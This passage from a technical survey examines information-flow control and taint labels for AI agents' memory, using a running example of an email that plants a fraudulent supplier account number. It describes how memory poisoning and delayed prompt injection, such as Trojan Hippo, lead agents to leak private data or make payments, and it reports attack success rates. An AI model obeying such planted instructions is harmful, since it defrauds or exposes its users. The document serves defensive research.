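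Labels also get lost when data moves between machines. TaintDroid can't recognise data that leaves the phone and comes back in a server's reply. Fu (2022), in *Scalable and Cost-Effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software*, points out that tools designed for a single process miss dependences between processes. Fu's tool tracks data across processes. In 12 distributed systems, it found 24 new vulnerabilities, 17 of which were later confirmed.

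### Dependence explosion in audit logs

Investigators of computer break-ins run into label creep when they trace a suspicious program or file backwards through an audit log, which records each time a process reads a file, opens a connection or starts another process. If the log treats a process as one unit, every output appears to depend on every earlier input. Researchers call this *dependence explosion*. A floating label would record the same dependences if each input had its own label.

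The number of false dependences grows quickly. If a mail program handles 1,000 messages in turn and writes one file for each, the first file appears to depend on one message, the second on two, and so on up to 1,000. That makes 500,500 apparent dependences, of which only 1,000 are real.

Lee, Zhang and Xu illustrate the problem with a staged attack in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. In 29 minutes, a user visits 11 websites and receives 14 emails, one of which contains a malicious link. When the user clicks the link, the browser downloads a program that opens a back door into the computer. An administrator later traces the program back to the browser, but the log contains 225 network connections, any of which could have delivered it.

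The browser queues file-saving jobs and carries them out later, so the timing of its connections doesn't show which one led to the file. The last connection before the save was to Google. An earlier method that split each run at its network reads produced a smaller graph of possible causes, but it also cut the link to the malicious email, so the administrator's list of suspects would have omitted the real one.

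### Dividing a process into units

Most long-running programs run a loop that waits for something to happen, deals with it, and goes back to waiting. Each pass through the loop usually handles a single request, email or web page. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs, from web servers to text editors, and found such loops in all of them. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass as a separate *unit*.

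BEEP monitors a program during a few training runs and identifies the outermost loops, and those directly inside them, that read input or produce output. It then adds instructions to the program that mark the start of each unit in the audit log.

Some units depend on each other, however. In the Apache web server, one part of the program accepts a connection and queues its details, and another part takes them from the queue and answers the request. BEEP has to link those two units to connect a request to its answer. But it can't link every pair of units that share memory, because every request also updates the same log buffer, and following that buffer would connect all the requests again.

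BEEP separates the two cases by looking at which objects in memory an instruction touches. The details of a connection are a new object for each request, so BEEP records instructions that handle them. The log buffer is the same object every time, so BEEP ignores instructions that touch it. Ignoring the buffer is a choice about what counts as dependence, since each request does change the buffer's contents for the next one.

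Lee and colleagues had someone who wasn't an author use a prepared computer for a day. They then picked 100 files accessed that day and traced each one back, with and without BEEP. For 74 of the files, the graph was more than ten times larger without BEEP, which was their definition of dependence explosion. BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller across all 100 files and about 41 times smaller in the staged attacks. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger.

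In one of the staged attacks, the attacker broke in and edited the command history, a stored file that resembles an agent's memory. The shell (the program that runs typed commands) saves the user's commands there and reads the file whenever a new session starts. The standard log therefore linked every later session to the attacker, along with every program the user started from those sessions, and the resulting damage graph covered 348 processes and 512 files. BEEP's graph had four processes and one file, because BEEP treats reading the history and running a command as separate units and found no link between them.

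That result is correct as long as the user never reruns a line from the edited history. If the attacker had planted a command there and the user had recalled it, the attacker's text would have passed through the shell's memory and been run as a command. BEEP would probably have missed this, because its training runs found 38 instructions in this shell that carry data between units, and its selection rule discarded all of them. In another test, BEEP did follow a copy-and-paste inside a text editor and correctly identified which of three secret files an employee had leaked.

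BEEP gives up soundness for much greater precision. That tradeoff suits an investigator who can check the result, but it is riskier for a system that must decide automatically whether to allow a payment. BEEP also needs training runs for each program, and without them it treats the whole process as one unit.

### Fresh contexts and sealed results

BEEP divides up a run to help people reading the log. Asbestos and LIO, a programming library, divide up the work itself so that labels never mix.

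Asbestos limits label creep with *event processes*, isolated contexts inside one process. In its web server, each user's session gets an event process with its own labels and private data. Ann's request raises only the label of her context, so the server can still reply to Ben. Starting a full copy of the server for each user would give the same protection, but the machine would have to manage thousands of processes. Event processes used about one and a half pages of memory per user.

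For this to work, the program's tasks have to fall into groups that rarely need each other's data. Asbestos relies on a small trusted program to sort incoming requests into the right group. If that program assigned Ben's connection to Ann, the system would still enforce the labels, but they would protect the wrong person's data. Information that users want to share has to go through another component with permission to release it.

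*Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, by Stefan, Russo and colleagues, describes LIO, a library for Haskell. A program that uses LIO has one floating label, called the current label, but can also hold sealed values that have their own labels. The current label rises when the program opens a sealed value, but not when it stores the value, passes it on or reads its label.

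Sealing alone doesn't stop label creep, because a program that opens one value after another ends up with all their labels. LIO therefore has a function named toLabeled, which runs part of a program in a separate context. Suppose a program with a public current label needs the average of some secret salaries:

1. The program calls toLabeled with the code that computes the average.
2. That code opens the salaries, and the current label rises to secret.
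3. While the label is secret, LIO blocks the code from writing to anything public.
4. When the code finishes, LIO seals the average with a secret label and sets the current label back to public.
5. The program carries on and can still write to public files. Its label rises again only if it opens the average.

Sabelfeld and Myers warned against lowering a label in this way, so LIO has to restrict how the inner code can affect the rest of the program. The rest of the program can't branch on the average without opening it. Errors can't escape from the inner code either, because a program could otherwise reveal that a salary was above some figure by failing on purpose. The guarantees don't cover whether the inner code finishes or how long it takes, so information can still leak in those two ways.

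LIO can also set a *clearance*, an upper limit on the current label. A program that tries to read data labeled above its clearance gets an error instead of a higher label. This limits label creep by denying access to data, so it suits tasks where the programmer knows in advance what data the program will need.

Using toLabeled helps only if a program can do most of its work without reading the result. A program can store the average without opening it, but if it has to make a decision based on the average, it must open it, and everything it does afterwards gets the secret label.

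### Which of these conditions an agent's memory meets

An agent's memory has some of the structure that these systems rely on. Its entries are separate records, so each can have its own label, like the rows in the Asbestos database. An agent that retrieves three entries then needs to join only three labels. Sessions can also serve as separate contexts, because each one can start with a clean label and take on only the labels of what it reads. Separate contexts help in simulated agent systems, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) found that no arrangement of agents prevented label creep entirely.

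Merging entries removes much of this structure. An entry that combines material from several sources has one label for everything in it, like an array in TaintDroid. Resin could label parts of a text separately because a program that joins two strings copies their bytes. A language model writes a summary as new text, so no copied bytes carry the old labels, even where the summary repeats an account number exactly.

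BEEP's units don't transfer easily either. Anthropic's Dreams feature gives a model up to 100 transcripts at once, with no loop that handles them one at a time. A tracker would also miss real dependences if it ignored the running summary that the 2025 version of Mem0 puts into every extraction prompt, because the summary is there to influence what the model writes. BEEP could ignore Apache's log buffer, which every step also used, because the buffer's contents didn't affect how Apache answered a request.

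LIO's sealed results would suit stored entries, and some agent designs pass the planning model an opaque reference instead of the text. Ordinary retrieval puts the text into the context window, which amounts to opening every sealed value at once. If the memory system had stored Acme's two account numbers as separate entries, the agent could have retrieved only the contract account and paid it under a trusted label. Once the system merges them, the agent can't read the contract account without also reading the one from the email.

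## What happens when every model output inherits every label

When an agent reads the merged Acme entry and proposes a payment, its tracker has to label the proposal. The simplest sound rule gives a model's output the join of the labels of everything in the context window. If the context C contains items c with labels ℓ(c), the output gets the label

L = ⊔ ℓ(c), over every c in C.

One approach gives each model output the labels of every item in the model's context, including the user's request, tool results, retrieved memories and the model's own earlier replies. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach naive because it assumes that every item affected the output.

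The basic planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* keeps one label for the whole conversation and raises it as new messages arrive. It gives this label to every tool call the model requests and to each argument of the call. In effect, the conversation has a floating label, like a process in ADEPT-50.

Some labels list the people who may read a document. Joining two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. Each further document can shorten the list but never lengthen it, so a summary of many documents may have no permitted readers.

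### Proving the rule sound

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small programming language for agents that follows this rule. A conversation's label covers every message the program has sent to the model, and anything the program computes from a reply gets at least that label. They give a machine-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference.

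Because a model chooses its words partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outputs. Take two starting points that differ only in labelled data. If the program always finishes, an observer who can see only unlabelled results sees each result with the same probability in both cases. If it sometimes gets stuck, the distance Δ between the two sets of probabilities is limited by

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

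where d₁ and d₂ are the chances of getting stuck. With chances of 2% and 4%, for example, the distance is at most 3%. The proof doesn't assume that the model behaves well, so it covers a model that obeys every instruction in an attacker's email.

The join alone would not be enough for this proof, because a program can still leak a secret by skipping a step. In one example, a program tells the model that x is false, sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. LLMbda applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to conversations, so the program stops when it tries to send the conditional message.

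Full noninterference would mostly forbid an agent that has read a secret from calling any tool with publicly visible effects. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* therefore uses a weaker guarantee, which ignores what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of tool calls.

### Why the arithmetic gives nothing finer

A tracker for ordinary programs gets its precision from looking inside each operation. The same approach fails for a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. According to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one token's position to another's. Each layer has several attention heads, and the output of one head at position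 t is

oₜ = W · Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σ exp(sₜⱼ).

The sums run over all tokens up to position t. Here vᵢ is computed from token i, sₜᵢ scores how relevant token i is to position t, and W is a fixed table of numbers from training. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token has a positive weight aₜᵢ and is an operand of the sum. The propagation rule for addition therefore labels the result if any earlier token has a label. The model then adds its new token to the context and uses it to compute the next one too. Some models have layers that use only a window of recent tokens, but older text can still affect the output through other layers or through the tokens in between.

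When every model output inherits every label, the result is what Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call a taint explosion in *GIF*. They argue that noninterference is too strong a target for agents, because any token may weakly affect any later one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the problem as one of granularity, because a model reads its context as a single stream of tokens from several sources.

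A tracker could try to ignore tokens with very small weights. Xu and colleagues proved that, for small changes to a token, its effect through a head is at most its weight times a factor that depends on the model and the text. However, they also proved that the weights in a single run can mislead in both directions. A head can give nearly all its weight to a token and then multiply the result by zero, so the token has no effect. A token with almost no weight can also decide the output. Suppose a head chooses between a word in an email and a fixed default, and gives the email's word the weight

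a = 1 / (1 + e^(−20u)),

where the word itself sets u to −1 or 1. If u is −1, the weight is about two billionths and the model writes the default. If u is 1, the weight is almost 1 and the model writes something else. A tracker that watched only the first run would conclude that the model had ignored the email, although a different word there would have changed the answer. This is the skipped branch again, inside a single multiplication.

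Such extreme cases may be rare. In tests on Qwen3-8B, at least 11 of its 1,152 attention heads gave a weight of 0.01 or more to every input that the output used. Attention can therefore help a tool estimate influence, but a small weight doesn't prove that an input had no effect.

A transformer's arithmetic also doesn't separate explicit flows, such as repeating an account number, from implicit ones, such as using the number to decide whether to pay that account. In a program, a tool can tell the two apart by reading the code, but a transformer uses the same multiplications and additions for both. The difference appears only when someone compares the meaning of the input and the output, which is how Cai and colleagues distinguish them. Xu and colleagues count an input as used if the output copies or transforms it, or if the input determined a choice, a computed value or even the output's format.

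*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, therefore gives each model output the full join of the labels in the model's context, even if the model appears not to have used part of that context.

### The cost within one session

The rule is often right for a single model call. Xu and colleagues took prompt templates from 2,103 groups of open-source repositories, filled in the blanks with plausible values and ran them on four models. Three other language models then judged which values each output had used. Only 12–14% of the values had no visible effect on the output, so passing every value's label to the output would have been correct for at least 86% of them.

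An agent's context probably contains more unused text than these prompts did. A programmer who puts a blank in a template expects the model to use whatever fills it, but a memory search returns entries that resemble the task, whether or not the model will use them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* measured how the plain rule affects performance on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The basic planner ran on GPT-4o with no attacks, first without checks and then with them.

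| Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |

The policy let most travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, so performance on travel tasks didn't drop. In a separate test with attacks, the checks reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. *SPA*, which also keeps labels between requests, had a similar loss in performance. Turning on its checks reduced the share of multi-request tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%.

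Some of the blocked actions did depend on untrusted text, so these losses aren't a measure of overtainting. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a website. The purchase therefore depends on untrusted text and its untrusted label is correct, but the user still wants the purchase to go ahead. More precise tracking would keep the label, so only a check that removes it would let the purchase through.

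### How the label spreads through summaries

A session's label can be cleared by starting a new session, but a stored summary keeps its label and passes it on. Suppose a share p of memory entries has an untrusted label, and the memory system writes each new summary from k entries picked independently. A summary is clean only if all k entries are clean, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The share of new summaries with a label is therefore

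1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the system later summarises those summaries, again k at a time, each second-generation summary goes back to k² original entries and is clean only if all of them were. After n generations, the labelled share is

1 − (1 − p)^(kⁿ).

With p = 5% and k = 8, this gives 34% after one generation and 96% after two.

| Labelled at the start | Entries per summary | 1st generation | 2nd generation | 3rd generation |
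|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 5% | 3 | 14% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 8 | 34% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8 | 8% | 47% | 99% |

The average share of untrusted text stays at 5% from one generation of summaries to the next. With k = 8, a second-generation summary draws on 64 original entries, of which about three are untrusted on average. But a join labels the summary untrusted whether one of those entries is untrusted or all 64 are.

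Letting in less untrusted text delays the spread only briefly. The number of generations until half of the summaries have a label is

n = log(0.693 / p) / log k, for small p.

For k = 8, cutting p to a tenth of its value adds only about 1.1 generations.

*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, labels each memory item separately. This keeps unmerged entries usable but doesn't slow the spread of labels through summaries.

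### What slows the spread, and what speeds it up

The formula rests on three assumptions that don't hold in real memories: labelled entries are scattered evenly, the memory system picks entries independently, and each generation replaces the one before.

Memory systems usually merge entries about the same subject, which limits the spread of labels when untrusted entries are concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose a memory has 20 topics of equal size, two of which are half untrusted while the rest are clean. The overall untrusted share is again 5%. If summaries never cross topics, nearly every summary in those two topics is labeled after one generation, but the other 18 topics stay clean, so the labeled share never exceeds 10%. With topics of equal size, spreading untrusted entries evenly across topics is the worst case on average, because a second untrusted parent has no effect on a summary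 that is already labeled. An outsider could deliberately create this worst case by sending emails about every topic.

Narrower retrieval lowers k, and at k = 1, where the system rewrites each entry on its own, the labelled share never grows. Under the join rule, by contrast, a shared input passes its label to every output produced from it. The 2025 version of Mem0 keeps a running summary, so one untrusted message in that summary would label every fact extracted afterwards. In a Dreams job, one untrusted transcript out of 100 would label the entire new memory store.

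Keeping the original entries also helps. Suppose the memory system keeps everything, and each round adds as many summaries as there were original entries, drawing on the whole store with k = 8. The labelled share of new summaries then rises more slowly than before, to 34%, 82% and 98% in the first three rounds, and 45% of the whole store is still clean after the third. If the system writes summaries only from originals, the share stays at 34%. More importantly, 95% of the originals never get a label, so an agent that needs an exact account number can look up the original instead of reading a summary.

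### Simulated teams of agents

Gregory and colleagues studied how far system design can limit label creep if no label is ever removed. They simulated teams of agents that pass results to one another but did not run a language model. Each task was a random network of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. Most experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, which the simulation divided at random among five agents.

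Some of the calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. The simulated agents were stateful: once an agent had seen labelled material, everything it did afterwards had the label, even if it had only forwarded the material to someone else. Gregory and colleagues used this to represent persistent memory. They measured the loss of utility as

loss = calls that introduce the label or run under it / all calls.

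They compared each layout with an ideal one for the task, which links two agents directly if one needs the other's results and has no other links. A better layout could avoid the difference in loss between the two.

Layouts with more direct links did better because fewer agents picked up labels by forwarding other agents' results. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, the avoidable loss was about five percentage points for a star (where everything passes through one coordinator), four for a hierarchy and three for a ring. A full mesh, with a link between every pair of agents, did as well as the ideal layout. Across nine layouts, the correlation between loss and link density reached −0.96. In a separate test with one sensitive call per task, the avoidable loss grew with task length.

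Using more agents also reduced the loss, since each had a separate context and made fewer calls. But adding agents adds links that someone has to monitor. A mesh grows from 10 links with five agents to 190 with 20. A sparser random network came close to the mesh's performance with about 70% fewer links.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents reduced the loss in every layout because, as with clustered topics in a memory, a second label does no further harm to an agent that already has one. However, the avoidable part of the loss grew, because this grouping helped the ideal layout more than the others.

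Some loss remained even in the ideal layout. Part of it is due to the definition, which counts a sensitive call as a loss even if its label spreads no further. If 10 of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50%. The rest comes from calls that need labelled results and from agents that make harmless calls after sensitive ones. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design needs to be combined with a way to remove labels.

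A simulation without a language model can show what follows from the join rule over millions of runs. The result about the ideal layout is convincing because labels would combine the same way whichever language model was used. The simulation can't show how many of the labelled calls really depended on sensitive data, or how many a real policy would block. The correlation with density also partly follows from the simulation's assumption that labels spread through forwarding. Real agents may choose different tools after a refusal, and real tasks are not random networks. The simulation may also understate label creep in long-running agents, because each run covers a single task, while a real memory would carry its labels into the next one.

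### One email and eight suppliers

In the Acme example, one email is enough to stop payments to suppliers it never mentioned. Suppose the company has eight suppliers and users type in each invoice amount, so the email is the only outside text involved.

| Step | What the model reads | Label of its output |
|---|---|---|
| March: merges the Acme entries | contract notes, email | untrusted |
| April: tries to pay Acme's contract account | request, merged entry | untrusted; the check stops the payment |
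| April: saves a note about the stopped payment | request, merged entry | untrusted |
| May: writes an overview of all suppliers | merged entry, seven clean entries | untrusted |
| June: tries to pay another supplier | request, overview | untrusted; the check stops the payment |

From June, the check stops payments to all eight suppliers if the agent takes their details from the overview. Only the payment to Acme can contain anything from the email. If a label counts as correct only when content from the email carried over, at most one of these eight labels is correct, a precision of at most 12.5%.

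The seven other alarms would have been useful if the email had also told the company to send every supplier's payments to a new account, because a model that followed it could then have changed all eight entries in the overview. The join puts the email's label on all eight, whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

But under the company's policy, the finance team would have to phone eight vendors because of one email. Zhong and colleagues warn that people who have to confirm one action after another get tired and start approving them without looking. If that happens here, the payment to the account ending in 9082 will go through along with the seven harmless ones.

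## How labels are lost between writing and recall

The email's label can stop a payment only if it is still attached when the agent rereads its memory. A memory system can drop the label at several points between March and April without causing a visible error.

### Labels that last for one run

*MemLineage* notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. A tracker like this would block a payment to the new account on the day the email arrives, because the email is still in the context window. But the April session starts without those labels, so it loads the memory entry and makes the payment.

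Retrieval can also give the text more authority than it originally had. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo* that agents typically load retrieved memories into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Developers train models to trust the system prompt more than tool output. The request supposedly from Acme reached the model as a stranger's email in March, but in April it appears in the system prompt, where defences that screen tool output don't examine it.

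### Why a signature is not enough

Many systems record who wrote each entry. The Acme entry might be labeled with the name of the agent or of the user whose memory it is, but neither name would show that the information came from the email.

A digital signature makes this kind of record hard to forge. The writer uses a private key to compute a short code from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the writer had read. The agent did write the Acme entry, so its signature is valid, and it would be just as valid if the new account number had come from a contract.

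*MemLineage* also stores a list of each entry's parents (the entries it drew on) and includes that list in what the writer signs. Removing a parent later would invalidate the signature. But the signature can't show that the list was complete when the writer signed it.

A two-session test shows the difference. In the first session, an agent retrieves an outside vendor's document and saves a summary of it under the user's name. In the second, the agent retrieves only the summary and tries to send an email that the document's author wanted sent.

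| Set-up | Trust level of the summary | Recorded parents | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | trusted | 0 | yes |
| Signatures only | trusted | 0 | yes |
| Ancestry preserved (MemLineage) | external | 1 | no |
| Recall withheld | trusted | 0 | no |

Signatures made no difference because the user's key had signed the summary. Withholding recall worked because the agent never saw the summary in the second session, although the summary was still marked as trusted, but it also prevented useful work. On four harmless tasks that relied on memory, the set-up without recall completed none, while MemLineage completed all four. Two of those tasks used an outside document to answer a question, and MemLineage allowed this because neither involved a sensitive action.

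The agent in this test followed a script, so the table shows what each defence does once an agent tries to send the email, not how often a real model would try. The same workflow on live models gave these results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Runs per set-up | Email sent, no defence | Email sent, MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 | 25% (11–47%) | 0% (0–16%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 20% (6–51%) | 0% (0–28%) |

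A third model, GPT-5.2, never tried to send the email in any set-up, so its runs don't test the defences. The other results are in the expected direction, but they are based on seven emails in total, and even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 16%.

A model can't be depended on to note its own sources. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, current agents can't reliably identify which source a statement came from when several share a context window. Prompts for condensing context also usually don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. The software that runs the tools can identify where each text came from, so it is in a better position to record the source.

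Data from another source can also appear to come from a trusted tool. If the agent enters the account ending in 9082 into the company's accounting system and reads it back a week later, the number appears to come from the accounting system. Lin and colleagues describe a defence, TMA-NM, that addresses such "trusted-tool echoes".

### Merges that drop the metadata

A label can be lost when a memory system merges two entries, if the code that builds the merged entry's metadata doesn't copy it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that extracts short lessons from an agent's past tasks and merges similar ones into guidelines. An earlier version built each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and dropped everything else without an error message, including the number of lessons behind each guideline and a tag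 that another team relied on.

In the Acme example, the contract notes and the email might each have a trust field. If the merging code copies only the text, date and topic, the combined entry has no trust field. A check that treats a missing field as clean will then let the payment through, while one that treats it as untrusted will block the payment and everything else the same code has merged.

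A later stage used the number of lessons to choose which guidelines to show the agent, so losing that number affected a feature the developers cared about. IBM's missing fields weren't security labels, though, and a lost trust label is easier to overlook because the agent completes more tasks without it.

Jayaram and colleagues now require the total number of lessons to be the same before and after every merge, and an automatic test checks this. A similar test for trust labels, which can't be summed, could check that each merged entry has the join of its parents' labels.

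Other memory systems keep the information that such a test would need. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), an updated entry inherits pointers to the sources of both the old entry and the new evidence. *MEMOIR* (2026) keeps the identifiers of all the source material and archives the original entries so that a developer can undo a merge. It also uses three different prompts to ask a language model whether the shorter text has lost anything, and requires at least two favourable answers. This check doesn't assess whether the text is trustworthy, so a merged Acme entry that faithfully reproduced both account numbers could pass. The system would still have to look up the sources and combine their labels.

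### Entries with no recorded parents

Preserving ancestry helps only if the system recorded it. Suppose the agent copies Acme's new account number from an email into a working file in March, and a background job later turns the file into memory entries. Because the job read only the file, it may save the account number's entry with no parents.

If the agent saves an entry without naming its parents, MemLineage uses the results of the latest memory lookup as the parents. In a test where there was no such lookup, the system treated the new entry as trusted, and the agent carried out the attacker's action. *MemLineage* calls trust the conservative default when there is no evidence of an untrusted parent, but for a payment check it is the permissive choice.

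A stricter mode refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents. It stopped this attack, but it also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which the agent acts on an instruction the user saved directly. The mode blocks both because neither a note typed by a user nor a summary whose parents went unrecorded has any parents on record. In strict mode, the agent could no longer use the finance team's contract notes to justify a payment to the account ending in 4417 without fresh confirmation or a recorded trusted parent.

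Auditors can't tell from the list of parents alone whether any parents are missing. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that auditors compare the list with a controlled run in which they know everything the agent read.

A system can avoid gaps by recording everything the model could see when it wrote an entry. LinEra, another system that Lin and colleagues discuss, does this so that deleting a message also deletes everything derived from it. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked through four messages at a time. If that 1% had come from strangers, an untrusted label would have spread to the same entries. The lower figure is close to the 3.9% that the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives for p = 1% and k = 4, so a memory system can record every possible parent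 without spreading labels too far if it summarises small pieces.

### Influence that leaves no text behind

An email can also affect what an agent stores without contributing a word to it. Suppose the agent's notes from the finance team include the reminder "Phone the vendor before paying an account that arrived by email." Acme then emails the company to say that long supplier records cause delays and to ask that they be kept short. The agent shortens the notes and drops the reminder. Every remaining word comes from the finance team, so a tracker that looks for text from the email finds none.

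This is an implicit flow, like the skipped assignment in Denning's program. Joining the labels of everything in the context would catch it, because the context included the email when the agent rewrote the notes. But if the agent decides not to save a new entry, the join has nothing to label.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes several ways outside text can affect what an agent saves. An agent may save something because a text contains an instruction to do so, because the content fits a vague instruction to keep "relevant" information, because its context window is full, or because it has just finished a task that looks worth repeating. Text that fits the agent's storage instructions can be saved without containing a command that a filter could recognise. Repeating a claim can make it seem important enough to keep. And because a full context window triggers a summary, a long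 email can determine when the agent condenses everything else it has read, even if the summary leaves the email out.

Attacks of these kinds succeeded about 50% of the time on average against two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* defines success as getting the attacker's statement, or a paraphrase of it, into memory. The figure therefore excludes the losses that are hardest to see, such as when an email only makes the agent drop the reminder.

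### Cleaning before or after the summary

Instead of relying on labels that might be lost, a developer could inspect each finished summary and remove anything harmful. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested this approach in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) using hostile language, which is easier to score automatically than untrustworthy information.

Researchers simulated short online discussions based on 200 political posts. For each post, they ran the discussion twice, telling the first agent to reply with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. The later agents had neutral instructions and saw the previous message and a running summary of fewer than 80 words. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

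With GPT-4o mini, the classifier scored every summary below 0.5, including those from the hostile runs, which averaged 0.085. But replies written after these apparently clean summaries averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the constructive ones. Some of this difference came from the previous message, which the agents could also read. When the agents saw only the summary, a difference of 0.097 remained, so the summaries carried hostility that the classifier missed.

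Wang and colleagues then compared several places to clean the text. The middle column below gives the difference between hostile and constructive runs for replies that followed a clean-looking summary. The last column gives the average difference across all later messages.

| What the system cleaned | After clean-looking summaries | All later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| Finished summaries above the threshold | 0.086 | 0.024 |
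| Toxic messages, kept out of the summary only | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Toxic messages, redacted before anyone stored them | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Toxic messages, rewritten before anyone stored them | 0.0006 | 0.007 |

The paper concludes that systems should clean text before summarising it. Its experiment supports a slightly different rule, that systems should clean the message everywhere, as the successful methods did. Keeping toxic messages out of the summary also happens before summarising, yet it left most of the hidden difference, probably because the next agent could still read the original message. The result for rewriting finished summaries is hard to interpret. The system was supposed to rewrite only summaries that scored above 0.5, and without cleaning, none did, so the large drop in the last column may have another cause.

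On Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, rewriting finished summaries reduced the hidden difference from 0.015 to 0.003, while cleaning the messages first reduced it about as much, to 0.005. Across all later messages, however, cleaning first left a difference of 0.031, compared with 0.081 for rewriting summaries. Early cleaning therefore worked better overall, but the study doesn't show that late cleaning always fails to remove hidden influence.

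A classifier checks a summary's wording, not the history that a taint label records. The sentence "Acme now uses account ending 9082" contains no threat, command or insult that would cause a filter to change it. Before the text is summarized, the system can still identify an email as the source of the number and could mask the number or label it.

### Delayed attacks and the cost of stopping them

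Trojan Hippo is an attack and a benchmark for measuring what happens when a label is lost for a long time. An email assistant reads a stranger's email and stores an instruction from it in memory. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as taxes or health. The assistant then emails the user's private details to the stranger.

Piet and colleagues tested four kinds of memory: a list that the agent maintains, Mem0, a searchable store of past conversations, and a window of the most recent history. An automated search adapted the emails to each memory and each defence. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of cases after 100 harmless sessions, depending on the memory. With GPT-5 mini, the range was 15–85%. The success rate didn't fall steadily as sessions passed, but it varied a lot with the order of the harmless conversations.

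They then tried four defences, each applied to the memory system. The next table shows the results for Gemini with two of the memories. Utility is the average success rate over seven kinds of harmless task.

| Defence | Mem0: utility | Mem0: attacks | Searchable store: utility | Searchable store: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 80% | 99% | 85% |
| Save only the user's messages | 76% | 10% | 89% | 5% |
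| Save nothing after opening the inbox | 66% | 5% | 71% | 5% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 79% | 20% | 89% | 30% |
| Keep a label with each entry | 65% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Gemini leaked data in 5% of cases even without memory, so memory may not be the cause of a 5% attack rate.

The averages don't show which tasks stop working. Saving only the user's messages prevents the agent from storing a stranger's words as its own, but it also makes the agent forget its own advice. With the searchable store, success on tasks that needed earlier advice fell from 95% to 25%. If the agent saves nothing after opening the inbox, it forgets whatever the user says in the rest of that session. The length limit works only if attackers need a lot of text, but the sentence about Acme's new account has only 34 characters.

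The last defence keeps labels from being lost when a session ends. A session becomes tainted when the agent opens the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry. Everything the agent saves in a tainted session gets a permanent label, and the agent can't send email until the session ends. Piet and colleagues prove that the delayed attack can't succeed under these rules, whatever the model does.

The proof assumes that every label survives in storage. Mem0 reads old entries when it reconciles them with a new fact, and an implementation has to count this read as a retrieval. Otherwise, an update in a clean session could rewrite a tainted entry and mark it clean.

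Keeping labels gave no better average utility than refusing to save anything after the agent had read the inbox, but it broke different tasks. The agent could remember what it had learned in an inbox session, but it could no longer answer email. It couldn't even send a reply the user had dictated in full, such as "Sounds good, see you at 4pm", because it had opened the message the user was answering.

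## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

The inbox contributed nothing to the reply that the user dictated, but the session's label still blocked it. *Selective propagation* tries to recognise cases like this. For each model call, the tracker estimates which inputs mattered and gives the output only their labels. If I is the set of inputs that the tracker considers influential, the output's label is

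L = ⊔ ℓ(c), over every c in I,

where the simple rule joins the labels of everything in the context.

A correct estimate makes the labels more precise without losing any real dependence. If the tracker wrongly leaves out an input, the damage depends on whether it keeps the output the model has already written or makes the model write a new one without the excluded inputs.

### Searching for a less restricted context

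Siddiqui and colleagues test whether the model could have managed without any of the more restricted documents. For a candidate label L′, they keep only the documents with labels at or below L′, and call this smaller context C|L′. The candidate passes if

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L′) ≤ λ.

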